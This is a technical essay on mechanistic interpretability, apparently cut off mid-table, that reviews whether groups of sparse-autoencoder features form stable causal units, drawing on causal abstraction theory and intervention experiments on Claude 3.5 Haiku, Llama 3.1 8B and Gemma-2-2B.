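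This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks each feature is a real part of the model, but the consequences for groups are less clear. Suppose one dictionary has a "say during" feature for historical texts and another for sports reports, while a second dictionary divides the same contexts into past and future events. No feature in one dictionary matches a feature in the other, but both pairs cover the same contexts. A "say during" group could then be more stable than any of its members.

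To test this, a researcher could form the group separately in each dictionary, add up what its members write into the model on the same prompts, and compare the two totals. Jaccard similarity would be useless here because the two groups share no features.

Changing the dictionary size causes a different problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight sparse autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A feature that lowered the error carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that raised it mostly repeated what was already there. They found both kinds, so the larger dictionaries don't just divide up the features of the smaller ones.

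They also found features in larger dictionaries that resemble several features of a smaller one combined. They explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only the "blue square" feature. Training penalises having many features active at once, so it favours the combined version even though it adds no information.

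Something like this seems to happen in practice. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder to break down the feature directions. It broke a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Researchers can undo ordinary feature splitting by grouping the pieces back together, but combined features are much harder to handle. Suppose the model computes with colour and shape separately, but the larger dictionary has nine features, one for each combination of red, green or blue with circle, square or triangle. The "blue" unit then consists of the features for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, while the "square" unit consists of those for red, green and blue squares. Both units include "blue square", but each feature can belong to only one group, so the groups can match the colour units or the shape units, but not both. In the smaller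 dictionary, every unit has its own feature.

A grouping may not survive a change of dictionary even though the model's units are the same. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique, complete and indivisible set of features exists, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

### Different circuits with the same function

A study of circuits shows that two analyses can look different without any detectable difference in what they describe. A circuit here is a set of connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs that is enough to perform a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Given "A B C D A B C", for example, the model should continue with "D".

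The experiment varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. It used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three runs for each and 75 circuits in total. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone would have suggested that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

But connections found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They argue that the search method has to select among redundant connections, and small differences in the input can change which ones it selects.

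To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, they had confirmed by direct intervention that the rules used different components, and the same tests found differences in both the connections and their function. The tests could have missed very small differences on the original task, and the study didn't examine individual features. But if features are similarly redundant, two groupings with different members could describe the same computation, and more than one could pass an intervention test.

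Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections found in most runs. A researcher could do the same for groups by keeping features together only if they are grouped together in most runs.

### Features that keep ending up together

Cao and colleagues have the best case for stability so far, because they combine guarantees about their distances with a search for features that repeatedly share a group. A new sample of text, or a retrained dictionary, will shift the clouds of points that represent the features in their method. They prove a limit on how much this can change the distance between two features:

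|D(i, j) − D(i′, j′)| ≤ D(i, i′) + D(j, j′)

Here i′ and j′ are the shifted versions of features i and j. The formula applies to straight-line distance between points. If each cloud moves by at most 0.5, the distance between the features changes by at most 1.

They also prove a condition under which a feature keeps its group. Suppose every group has a fixed centre, and each feature joins the group whose centre is nearest to its points on average. If a feature's average distance is 3 from the Texas centre and 5 from the "capital" centre, its margin is the difference, 2. The feature is certain to stay in the Texas group as long as its cloud of points moves by less than 1, half the margin. Cao and colleagues recommend leaving features with small margins ungrouped or marking them as uncertain.

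This is useful because it identifies the particular features that a new sample might move. It doesn't fully cover their own method, which merges groups step by step without fixed centres and assigns every feature to a group. It also concerns only the passages that activate a feature, so the two Austin features could have large margins and stay together in every sample even though they push the answer in opposite directions.

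For the search, Cao and colleagues collected about 18,000 prompts and sorted them into 500 sets by the model's internal activity. They chose a few interesting sets, built a graph of 200 features for each prompt, and reduced each graph to 10 groups. They then scored each pair of features by how often the two shared a group:

score = n(u and v together) / [n(u) + n(v) − n(u and v together)]

Here n(u) and n(v) are the numbers of graphs that contain features u and v. If u is in 40 graphs, v is in 30, and they share a group in 20, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. Spectral clustering on these scores produced what Cao and colleagues call modular feature groups. On prompts with increasing sequences, one group responded to opening brackets. Another contained features that detect a repeated pattern and help continue it, including one that is active on "03" after an earlier "02". Other sets of prompts produced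 groups for closing tags in web pages and for apostrophes.

A feature's role on one prompt can be a coincidence, so recurrence across many prompts is better evidence than a single graph. But the score can be low just because one feature appears in fewer graphs than the other. If u is in 40 graphs and v is in only 10 of those, they score 0.25 even if they share a group in all 10. Dividing by the number of graphs that contain both features would distinguish pairs that rarely appear together from pairs that appear together but are placed in different groups.

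A bigger concern is that the prompts don't supply independent measurements of similarity, because Cao and colleagues use the same distances for every prompt. Only the other features in the graph change, so two very close features will share a group almost every time, whatever the model does with them. The groups would be more convincing if the similarities were computed separately for each prompt, as ADAG does before averaging them. Features that kept ending up together would then have had similar causes and effects on many separate prompts.

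## When does a group of features act as one causal variable?

Two features can share a group on every run even if later layers use them in different ways. The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise, testable account of when later layers use a group as one unit. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one, in which interventions on the simpler model have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the detailed one.

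Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) defined a general form of this relation. Beckers and Halpern (2019) added a stricter form, called constructive abstraction, for groups of variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) generalised both and applied them to the units that interpretability researchers study.

### Partitions and value maps

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and mechanisms, the rules that compute each variable's value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. A neural network fits this description well, since researchers know every mechanism exactly and can set any activation. A diagram of supernodes can also be a causal model, with one variable per group, but only if someone specifies what values the groups can take and how they depend on each other.

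Constructive abstraction connects a detailed model L to a simple model H in two steps. First, a partition assigns a group of L's variables to each variable of H. This partition is what we have been calling a grouping, and any variables of L that belong to no group are its unmapped features. Second, each group gets a value map, a rule that computes the value of the corresponding variable in H from the activations of the group's members.

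If τ stands for all the value maps applied together, the requirement is

τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention τ(i)

for every intervention i that sets whole groups to states covered by the value maps. One can intervene on the features, let the network run and then summarise what happened. Or one can summarise the intervention first and run the simple model. Both routes must give the same value for every variable in H.

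### Two features and what follows them

Suppose a group has two features, a and b, and only one later feature, y, uses them. This table shows two states of the group, and the value of y under two different mechanisms:

| State (a, b) | a + b | If y = 2a + 2b | If y = 3a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Suppose y = 2a + 2b, where a and b are the activations of two features in a group. The sum a + b is then a valid value map for the group. If two states both have a sum of 4, a simple model in which y is twice the group's value correctly gives 8 for both. Lowering one feature and raising the other by the same amount changes nothing downstream, because the sum stays the same.

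If y = 3a + b, the sum a + b no longer works as the group's value, because the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) both sum to 4 but the simple model would have to map 4 to both 10 and 6. The group can still act as one variable if we use 3a + b as the value map. The states (3, 1) and (2, 4) then both have the value 10 and are interchangeable.

Now suppose that two later features use the group, with y = 3a + b and z = a + 3b. Anyone who knows y and z can work out both activations, since a = (3y − z)/8 and b = (3z − y)/8. A value that predicts both y and z therefore has to preserve both a and b, and no single number will do. (One could interleave the digits of a and b into one long number, but this would keep every detail and summarise nothing.)

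When later features add up their inputs, as here, one number is enough only if the effects of a are in a fixed proportion to the effects of b. The cosine similarity of their effects, which is ADAG's measure, must then be exactly 1 or −1. The earlier features A and B have a cosine of 0.8, so one number is not enough for them. A cosine of −1 works because the value map can be a difference. The two opposed Austin features could therefore be one variable if their effects are exactly opposite everywhere, although ADAG would keep them apart.

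Real networks won't meet such a condition exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. The researcher chooses a measure of error, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a way to combine the errors, such as an average. If y = 2.1a + 1.9b, for instance, the two states in the table give 8.2 and 7.8. A simple model that predicts 8 for both is off by 0.2, so the sum would be good enough for most purposes. The result depends on the choice of interventions, and an average can hide a few large errors that a worst-case measure would reveal.

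### What a partition leaves open

Geiger and colleagues show that any partition with value maps amounts to dropping some variables, merging the others into groups, and merging values that the simple model treats as the same. Researchers who draw a diagram of supernodes do the first two and usually skip the third. For example, the Dallas diagram doesn't show whether the value of the Texas group is a total, a maximum, or "on" or "off".

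Without the value maps, the diagram makes almost no causal claim. Suppose we group a Texas feature with a comma feature and let the group's value be the full list of both activations. The simple model can then do everything the detailed one does, because it has the same information. This grouping is a constructive abstraction, and so is any other grouping whose value maps keep every activation. Calling a group a unit is therefore informative only to the extent that its value map discards information.

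Discarding more detail can also improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues mention an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird learns to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

The usual interventions on supernodes do little to determine the value map. Researchers often multiply every member of a group by the same factor. If the group starts at (3, 1), this multiplies both a + b and 3a + b by that factor, so the results fit either map equally well.

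Even a value map that discards a lot of information may not determine the groups. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) describe an example in which a campaign chooses between advertisements, 99 people vote on its petition, and the petition succeeds if more than 49 vote yes. A simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each. This is a constructive abstraction because the outcome depends only on the total, so any other division of the voters would work just as well. If later layers use only the total of twelve Texas features, one group of twelve and two groups of six are both correct by this definition.

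### Groups that cause each other

Merging can also create a cycle that doesn't exist in the model. For example, in the chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", merging "Dallas" and "say Austin" into a group called "cities" would make the diagram show "cities" and "Texas" causing each other.

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) call a set of groups admissible only if no causal path leaves a group and later returns to it. Geiger and colleagues allow such cycles and treat the mechanisms as a set of equations to solve. For example, they merge the successive passes of a sorting algorithm into a cyclic model whose solutions are sorted lists. But such equations can have several solutions or none, and a reader can't follow a cyclic diagram from the prompt to the answer. Patel and colleagues' method can produce cycles because it ignores layers and edges.

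### The abstract invariance condition

We can check a proposed grouping and its value maps without guessing the simple model first. Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition is, in slightly simplified notation:

if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u))

Here v₁ and v₂ are two states of the detailed model, f applies the model's mechanisms, and u stands for outside influences, such as chance. If two states have the same summary, their immediate effects must also have the same summary.

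Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with a deliberately simplified model of cholesterol. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, and each is either high (1) or low (0):

| LDL | HDL | Risk of disease | LDL + HDL | LDL − HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 0 |

Total cholesterol violates the condition because a total of 1 can mean a risk of either 90 or 10 percent. The difference satisfies it because the only two states it merges have the same risk. The yes-or-no value map "LDL is high and HDL is low" would satisfy it too. More than one value map can therefore pass, but there is good reason to prefer the coarsest one that does, since it gives the strongest claim.

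They prove that a matching simple model exists exactly when the condition holds for the detailed model or for another model that no observation, intervention or counterfactual could distinguish from it. They build the simple model by taking any state with the right value, applying the detailed mechanisms and summarising the result. A single pair of states with equal values but different effects is enough to show that a value map is wrong.

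Records of a model's normal activity can't replace interventions. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, wealthy people are more likely to take both doses of a drug, and the drug helps only them. Among people who took both doses, 85 percent recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50 percent would. A simple model with one variable for "took both doses" can match all the records and still wrongly predict 85 percent for the intervention. A different simple model with the same variables gives the correct 50 percent, so the grouping doesn't cause the error. Likewise, the total of a Texas group might track the answer "Austin" on every prompt because both depend on something else.

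### Value maps that lose information

Researchers may want to keep a simple value map that mostly works, even if it violates the condition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) drops the condition. An intervention on the simple model then represents a random choice among the matching states of the detailed model, weighted by how often each state normally occurs.

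In one example, a simple model groups two insurance plans together as "a cheap plan." One leads to an approved claim 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so the effect of "a cheap plan" is ambiguous. One company sells the better plan to four out of five of its cheap-plan customers, so giving its customers a cheap plan leads to approval 74 percent of the time. At another company the proportions are reversed, and the figure is 26 percent. The simple model therefore needs a direct arrow from the company to the approval, although in the detailed model the company affects approval only through the plan it sells.

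The same method would let the sum a + b count as a causal variable when y = 3a + b. If three quarters of the states with a sum of 4 are (3, 1) and the rest are (1, 3), the simple model predicts an average y of 9. On prompts with the opposite proportions, it predicts 7. The simple model is a reasonable summary of how the original model behaves on a given set of prompts, but that is a much weaker claim than that the original model computes with the sum. Extra arrows would also make a diagram harder to read and would not correspond to direct connections between features.

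### Interchange interventions

Language models have too many possible states to check them all, so researchers use interchange interventions to test states that real inputs produce. They run the model on a source input and record the state of a group. Then they run it on a base input with the group fixed to the recorded state, and compare the output with the simple model's prediction.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that shows how this works. It receives two pairs of symbols and answers yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. If we write the first pair as x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1, two neurons in the network handle it:

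h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The neurons h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the pair matches, and exactly one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The value map assigns "match" if h₁ = h₂ and "different" otherwise. Later neurons give h₁ and h₂ equal weights, so which of the two is active doesn't affect them.

These two neurons form a clear causal unit even though they are never active on the same input, so features don't need similar activation to belong together. ADAG or a method based on activating passages could easily put these two in separate groups.

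In the base input 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values on a source input that starts with 1, 0, the network outputs yes, as it would if neither pair matched. The simple model also outputs yes when we set its first variable to "different".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the network and the simple model give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, it is ordinary accuracy. Geiger and colleagues also built a version of the network for three kinds of shape, which has 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for one group, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each group. They verified with code that this network matches the simple model perfectly. A language model has too many possible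 inputs to test every combination, so researchers can only test a sample.

Some of this accuracy may come from pairs where the base and source have the same value, so the simple model predicts no change. If half of the sampled pairs are like this, swapping a group with no influence on the output would score 50 percent. It is therefore important to report how often the simple model predicts a change, and how accurate the match is in those cases. The score also compares only outputs, whereas the definition of constructive abstraction covers every variable in the simple model.

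This test doesn't require a formula for the value map. Geiger and colleagues assign each recorded state of a group the value that the simple model's variable has on the same input. If two inputs produce the same state but the variable has different values on them, the proposed relation fails. States that never occur get no value.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the same relation by changing everything that the hypothesis treats as unimportant and checking that performance stays the same. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable's value instead, to see whether the predicted effect follows.

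The researcher's hypothesis consists of a simple causal model and a list of which parts of the network correspond to its variables. To test it, the researcher works backwards from the output. For each variable, they randomly pick another input on which the causal model gives that variable the same value, and use the network's activations from that input. They then do the same for the variable's own causes, and the activations for each cause can come from a different input. For the parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out, they use activations from any input. The score is how much of the network's original performance remains.

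In the Dallas example, we could replace the Texas group's activations with those from a prompt about Houston. Both cities are in Texas, so if the group's value is just the U.S. state, the model should still answer "Austin". We would also give the unmapped features activations from unrelated prompts. An ordinary interchange intervention doesn't change those features, so it can't show whether we were right to omit them from the diagram.

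A value map that keeps every detail would trivially pass this test, just as it trivially satisfies the formal definition. Two inputs would have the same value only if they put the group in exactly the same state, so the swap would change nothing.

### What swapping whole groups leaves untested

Each intervention tests a different part of the definition:

| Intervention | What it tests | Method |
|---|---|---|
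| Use the group's state from an input with a different value | Whether the value has the predicted effect | Interchange interventions |
| Use the group's state from an input with the same value | Whether equal-valued states that real inputs produce are interchangeable | Causal scrubbing, and interchange interventions if the sample includes such pairs |
| Use the unmapped features' state from a random input | Whether the omitted features are irrelevant | Causal scrubbing |
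| Combine members' activations from different inputs, or set them by hand | Whether other equal-valued states are interchangeable | Neither, as a rule |

The last row matters because a whole-group swap always copies activations that occurred together. Lorenz and Tull prove that passing every interchange test is the same as constructive abstraction restricted to states in which each group's activations occur on some input.

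Suppose again that y = 3a + b, but that a is three times b on every input. The group's states are then (3, 1), (6, 2) and so on, with y equal to 10, 20 and so on. A simple model that uses the sum as the value map and predicts y = 2.5 × (a + b) gets all of these right. It would have perfect interchange intervention accuracy and would also pass causal scrubbing. But if we take a = 6 from one input and b = 1 from another, the sum is 7 and the simple model predicts 17.5, while the real value is 19. The error is larger for the state (1, 3), where the simple model predicts 10 and the real value is 6.

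Swapping all the Texas features at once doesn't show that one Texas feature can make up for another. To test that, a researcher has to lower one and raise another.

It is debatable how much a failure on such a state should count. If a is always three times b, then the sum and 3a + b make the same predictions about everything the model normally does, so arguably neither is more correct. Forcing a network into a state that no input produces might also trigger behaviour that plays no part in its usual computation. But researchers use groups to predict what happens when they suppress or amplify features, and these interventions often produce such states. The proportion between a and b could also change on a new kind of prompt, in which case only 3a + b would still be right.

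### Is this what it means to implement a computation?

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to implement an algorithm. An early answer was that the system's states must correspond to the algorithm's states and occur in the same order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that, if any correspondence counts, almost any object implements almost any algorithm. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the algorithm.

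Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this reply using constructive abstraction. They argue that a system implements a computation if we can re-describe the system, without losing information, so that the computation is a constructive abstraction of it. On this view, the Dallas diagram is right if Claude 3.5 Haiku implements the computation it shows, and "Texas" is a real unit if it corresponds to a variable in that computation.

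Their argument relies on the view that explaining something means knowing what would have made a difference to it. A constructive abstraction answers every question of this kind that we can state in the simple model's terms. It also allows for error, and many philosophers think that representation requires the possibility of error. If, on a prompt about Oakland, a group takes the value that normally stands for Texas, we can say that the model has misrepresented Oakland, which would help explain a wrong answer.

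They allow re-description because trained networks rarely store one variable in one set of neurons. When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, they found no sets of neurons that matched the simple model, but they did find a match after rotating the activations, which describes the same activity using new directions. Feature dictionaries serve a similar purpose, but unlike a rotation, they leave an error. They also have more features than there are activations, so different combinations of features can rebuild the same activity.

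The account is weakest on how much re-description to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but we can infer this from the two results it does compute. If we re-describe the circuit in those terms, it implements the simple model. To "set" the first variable in this circuit, we would have to fix one component and also rewrite the rule for another. Many people would say that the circuit uses a different method from the simple model. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if re-description is unlimited, then under mild conditions a network implements every algorithm that solves its task.

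Geiger, Harding and Icard accept these cases as implementation but deny that all of them provide good explanations. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do on untested inputs. If a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. That prediction is reliable only if the variables in the explanation correspond to something the child naturally uses, and will therefore use again for arrows.

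This suggests that a group's members and value map should stay fixed when the group is tested on new prompts. Suppose a researcher forms a Texas group and fixes its value map using prompts about Dallas. If the group is part of how the model finds state capitals, the same members and map should also predict the effect of interventions on prompts about Houston or El Paso. If the researcher has to choose a new map for every city, the group might pass the formal test each time and still explain very little.

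## What have interventions on groups of features shown?

Published interventions on groups of features are cruder than the interchange interventions that test for causal abstraction. Researchers usually multiply every feature in a group by the same number, or add a large multiple of its normal contribution. They then check whether the model's answer changes in the way the group's name suggests.

### The first experiments on the Dallas prompt

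Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before they intervened, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. They set each group, one at a time, to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and suppressing "capital" did the reverse. Both interventions weakened "say Austin".

Suppressing the "Dallas" group of features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capitals of other states, while suppressing the "say a capital" group led it to give completions that weren't capitals. Almost any serious damage to a model might stop it from saying "Austin", but random damage is unlikely to produce these two different kinds of mistake.

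They also tried to change the answer to a specific different one. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state. They made similar swaps with other places, and had to activate the new features more strongly when the place wasn't a U.S. state, which they suggest is because such features fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

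However, the intervention method guaranteed some of the agreement between the graph and the model. The method, which Ameisen and colleagues describe, holds activations before a chosen layer at values that follow from the graph's direct effects, so only later layers and the output can differ from the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output. They also chose their case studies from their successes, and say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

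### Removing ADAG's groups one at a time

Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the 64 groups that ADAG formed from questions about state capitals. They set all the neurons in one group to zero and recorded the next-token probabilities. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent.

| Group removed | Most likely answers |
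|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Removing the first group leaves the model able to find the right state, but it no longer goes on to name the capital. Removing the second greatly lowers the model's confidence about which state the question refers to. The last group normally works against the answer, so removing it makes "Austin" slightly more likely. Arora and colleagues report results for 25 groups on this prompt, and removing any of the 21 not in the table leaves the probability of "Austin" between 94 and 97 percent. Those 21 groups are a rough control, since they show that removing a group usually has little effect on the answer.

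The "capital city first token" group has a similar effect on two other questions. Removing it makes the model answer "California" with 87.1 percent probability when the correct answer is "Sacramento", and raises the probability of "Georgia" to 96.5 percent when the correct answer is "Atlanta". The group has the same members for all three questions, which makes it more plausible that it is a reusable part of the computation.

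The groups for particular places are less consistent. Removing "Los Angeles California" leaves "Sacramento" at 89.1 percent, only a few points lower than after removing most other groups. Perhaps other groups also carry the information that the state is California, or perhaps the group's name is misleading. Removing a single group can't distinguish between these explanations, because a backup path could compensate for the loss of a group that the model normally uses.

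ADAG's other test shows how poorly a group's label can match its effect. In the test prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues sampled 50 answers under each intervention, and a language model judged how many gave harmful advice. Without intervention, 28 percent did.

| Group | Harmful answers, group removed | Harmful answers, group doubled |
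|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The first group does what its label suggests. The second responds to the user's word "ridiculous", and doubling this group makes harmful answers far more common. Removing the third, supposedly about medication safety, eliminated the harmful answers, and removing the fourth, supposedly about unsafe advice, doubled them. All four groups clearly affect the answer, but the labels of the last two suggest the wrong effect.

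### The missing step in two-step questions

Patel and colleagues tested many more prompts, using 100 questions they wrote about capitals, 50 with a U.S. state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. They checked whether their pipeline had formed a group for that step, and it had for 97 of the questions. For two of the other three, the pruned graph contained suitable features that the pipeline had left out. For the third, the graph contained none.

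In Gemma-2-2B, setting one of these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. The increase is more informative, because removing almost anything useful can lower that probability, but it's harder to see why doubling an irrelevant group would raise it.

However, the figure of 97 mainly reflects how the groups were labeled. A program searched the group labels for the state or country, and people corrected its mistakes. A group called "Texas" would count even if it contained only half of the relevant features or included several that belonged elsewhere.

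### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo carried out the largest test of this kind, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They used four types of prompt, each of which needs two steps:

- the capital of the state containing a city (50 states)
- the author of the book featuring a character (10 books)
- the founder of the company that makes a product (12 products)
- the first name of the painter of a painting (10 paintings)

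In a swap test, the researcher suppresses the groups tied to one entity and amplifies those tied to another. Gemma normally answers "Indianapolis" when asked for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. When Birardi and Paulo suppressed the Indiana groups and amplified groups from a prompt about Minnesota, the answer began with "St", for Saint Paul. Their default settings add −2 times the normal contribution of each suppressed feature and 20 times that of each amplified one. The model's attention patterns can change during the test, whereas an attribution graph holds them fixed.

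A swap succeeds if the new answer appears anywhere in the model's short continuation. Part of a name is enough, such as "Harper" for Harper Lee. This rule is lenient, but it also applies to two kinds of control. The first, a matched random control, makes the same intervention on random features from outside the named groups, with the same number of features and the same distribution over layers. Birardi and Paulo drew three random sets for each pair of entities. The second control uses the most influential features in the attribution graphs, regardless of label, taking just enough to match the total influence of the labelled features.

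| Prompts about | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For U.S. states, the labelled groups succeeded and the most influential features failed on 1,686 pairs, while the reverse happened on 5. The difference for paintings is much less certain. The two methods were compared on only 56 of the 90 pairs, where the labelled groups succeeded 16.1 percent of the time and the most influential features 7.1 percent, a gap that could easily be chance.

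The random control sets have as many features as the group being tested but may have less influence on the answer, and the influential sets match the group's total influence with fewer features. Comparison with random features is also a weak test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a group of neurons that passed it but showed no sign of carrying anything specific to the questions asked. Swap tests partly avoid this problem, because a group that only promoted capitals in general wouldn't turn "Indianapolis" into "Saint Paul".

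Not all successful swaps achieve the best result, in which the new answer's score rises, the old answer's score falls, and the new answer overtakes the old one at the first generated token. This happened for only 34.9 percent of the U.S. pairs, compared with 15.3 percent for random features. In many other cases both scores fell, but the old answer's fell further. The model may then name the right capital a few words later.

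### Does the search inflate the result?

The 72.8 percent comes from trying several interventions on each pair and counting the pair as a success if any of them works. Each type of prompt has three concepts, such as city, state and capital, and Birardi and Paulo tried all seven ways of including one, two or all three of them. If a swap failed at strength 20, they tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 20, followed by six more in the range where the output was changing fastest. For U.S. states, the steps contribute as follows:

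| Concepts included | Strength | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All three for every pair | 20 | 31.4% |
| All three for every pair | Best found | 43.1% |
| State and capital for every pair | 20 | 43.6% |
| Best combination for each pair | 20 | 69.8% |
| Best combination for each pair | Best found | 72.8% |

Most of the increase comes from choosing a different combination for each pair. All three conditions included a search over strengths, but the labelled groups had seven combinations to choose from for each pair, while the random control had three attempts and the influential features had one set. The comparison in the main results therefore somewhat favours the labelled groups.

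But chance can't explain much of the difference. Birardi and Paulo report that a single random set succeeds 4.6 percent of the time at the default settings. If seven such attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 28 percent of the time, far below 69.8 percent. (The 4.6 percent is hard to reconcile with the 0.7 percent they report for the best of several random attempts, since taking the best can't lower the rate. Elsewhere they give 0.2 percent for the default settings, so 4.6 percent is the less favourable figure for their method.) For influential features, the comparison with labelled groups is fairer when all three concepts are included and only the strength varies. The labelled groups then succeed 43.1 percent of the time and the influential features 4.2 percent.

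So the search weakens the claim that these groups redirect the model on nearly three quarters of pairs, because a user who had to choose one combination in advance would succeed less than half the time at the default strength. It doesn't weaken the claim that the labelled features are far more specific than the controls, except for paintings, where the best fixed choice succeeds only 6.7 percent of the time and the search produces most of the successes.

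The search also shows that including more groups often makes a swap worse. For books, amplifying the groups for the book and its author works on 66.7 percent of pairs, but adding the character's groups reduces this to 5.6 percent. Birardi and Paulo think that the character's features encode the input rather than the answer the model should give, and therefore interfere with that answer.

Too much strength causes problems as well. Most of the swaps that the search rescued worked at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 rescued none of the 80 near misses tested. At strength 20, some swaps to Oklahoma made the model begin with a fragment of programming code and then name Tulsa, whereas at strength 5 it named Oklahoma City. A swap may therefore fail because the intervention was too strong, even if the group is right.

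Other failures suggest that groups were mislabelled. When Birardi and Paulo amplified a "company" group to turn an answer about Windows into one about Oculus, the model favoured "Rift", the name of an Oculus product, over "Palmer", the first name of Oculus's founder. They suspect that the group represents the product's identity. A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of "Topeka". The Kansas features may represent the state's cities in general.

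Paintings were difficult partly because first names such as "Claude" have many uses unrelated to painters, and because the group for a painter largely overlaps with the group for the painter's first name. These graphs also had the highest share of error nodes, so the dictionary missed more of the computation. In one of the few successes, the model still gave "Georges" a higher probability than "Claude", which reached only about 6 percent.

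### Stopping the old answer is easy

Random features were surprisingly good at stopping the original answer. This table shows how often it disappeared from the output at the default settings:

| Prompts about | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. states | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three of the four domains, random features removed the old answer more often than the labelled groups did. Birardi and Paulo explain that any broad enough disruption can stop an answer, but producing a specific new answer requires features that represent it. The random interventions also included amplification at strength 20, which probably caused much of the disruption.

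Suppression alone is weak evidence for a group's label. If suppressing a group labeled "Texas" stops the model from saying "Austin", the group may represent Texas, or the intervention may just have disrupted the model. ADAG's results are more convincing because setting most groups to zero barely changed the answer, and the few groups that mattered changed it in different ways.

### Human and automatic groups for Dallas

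Researchers can use the same test to compare two groupings of one graph. A manual grouping was available only for the Dallas prompt, so Birardi and Paulo used Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source. They suppressed the same source features every time and varied only the features they amplified to produce "Austin".

| Features amplified | States redirected to "Austin" | Average features per attempt | Average influence per attempt |
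|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grouping (458 features in 8 groups) | 40 of 49 | 96.5 | 0.067 |
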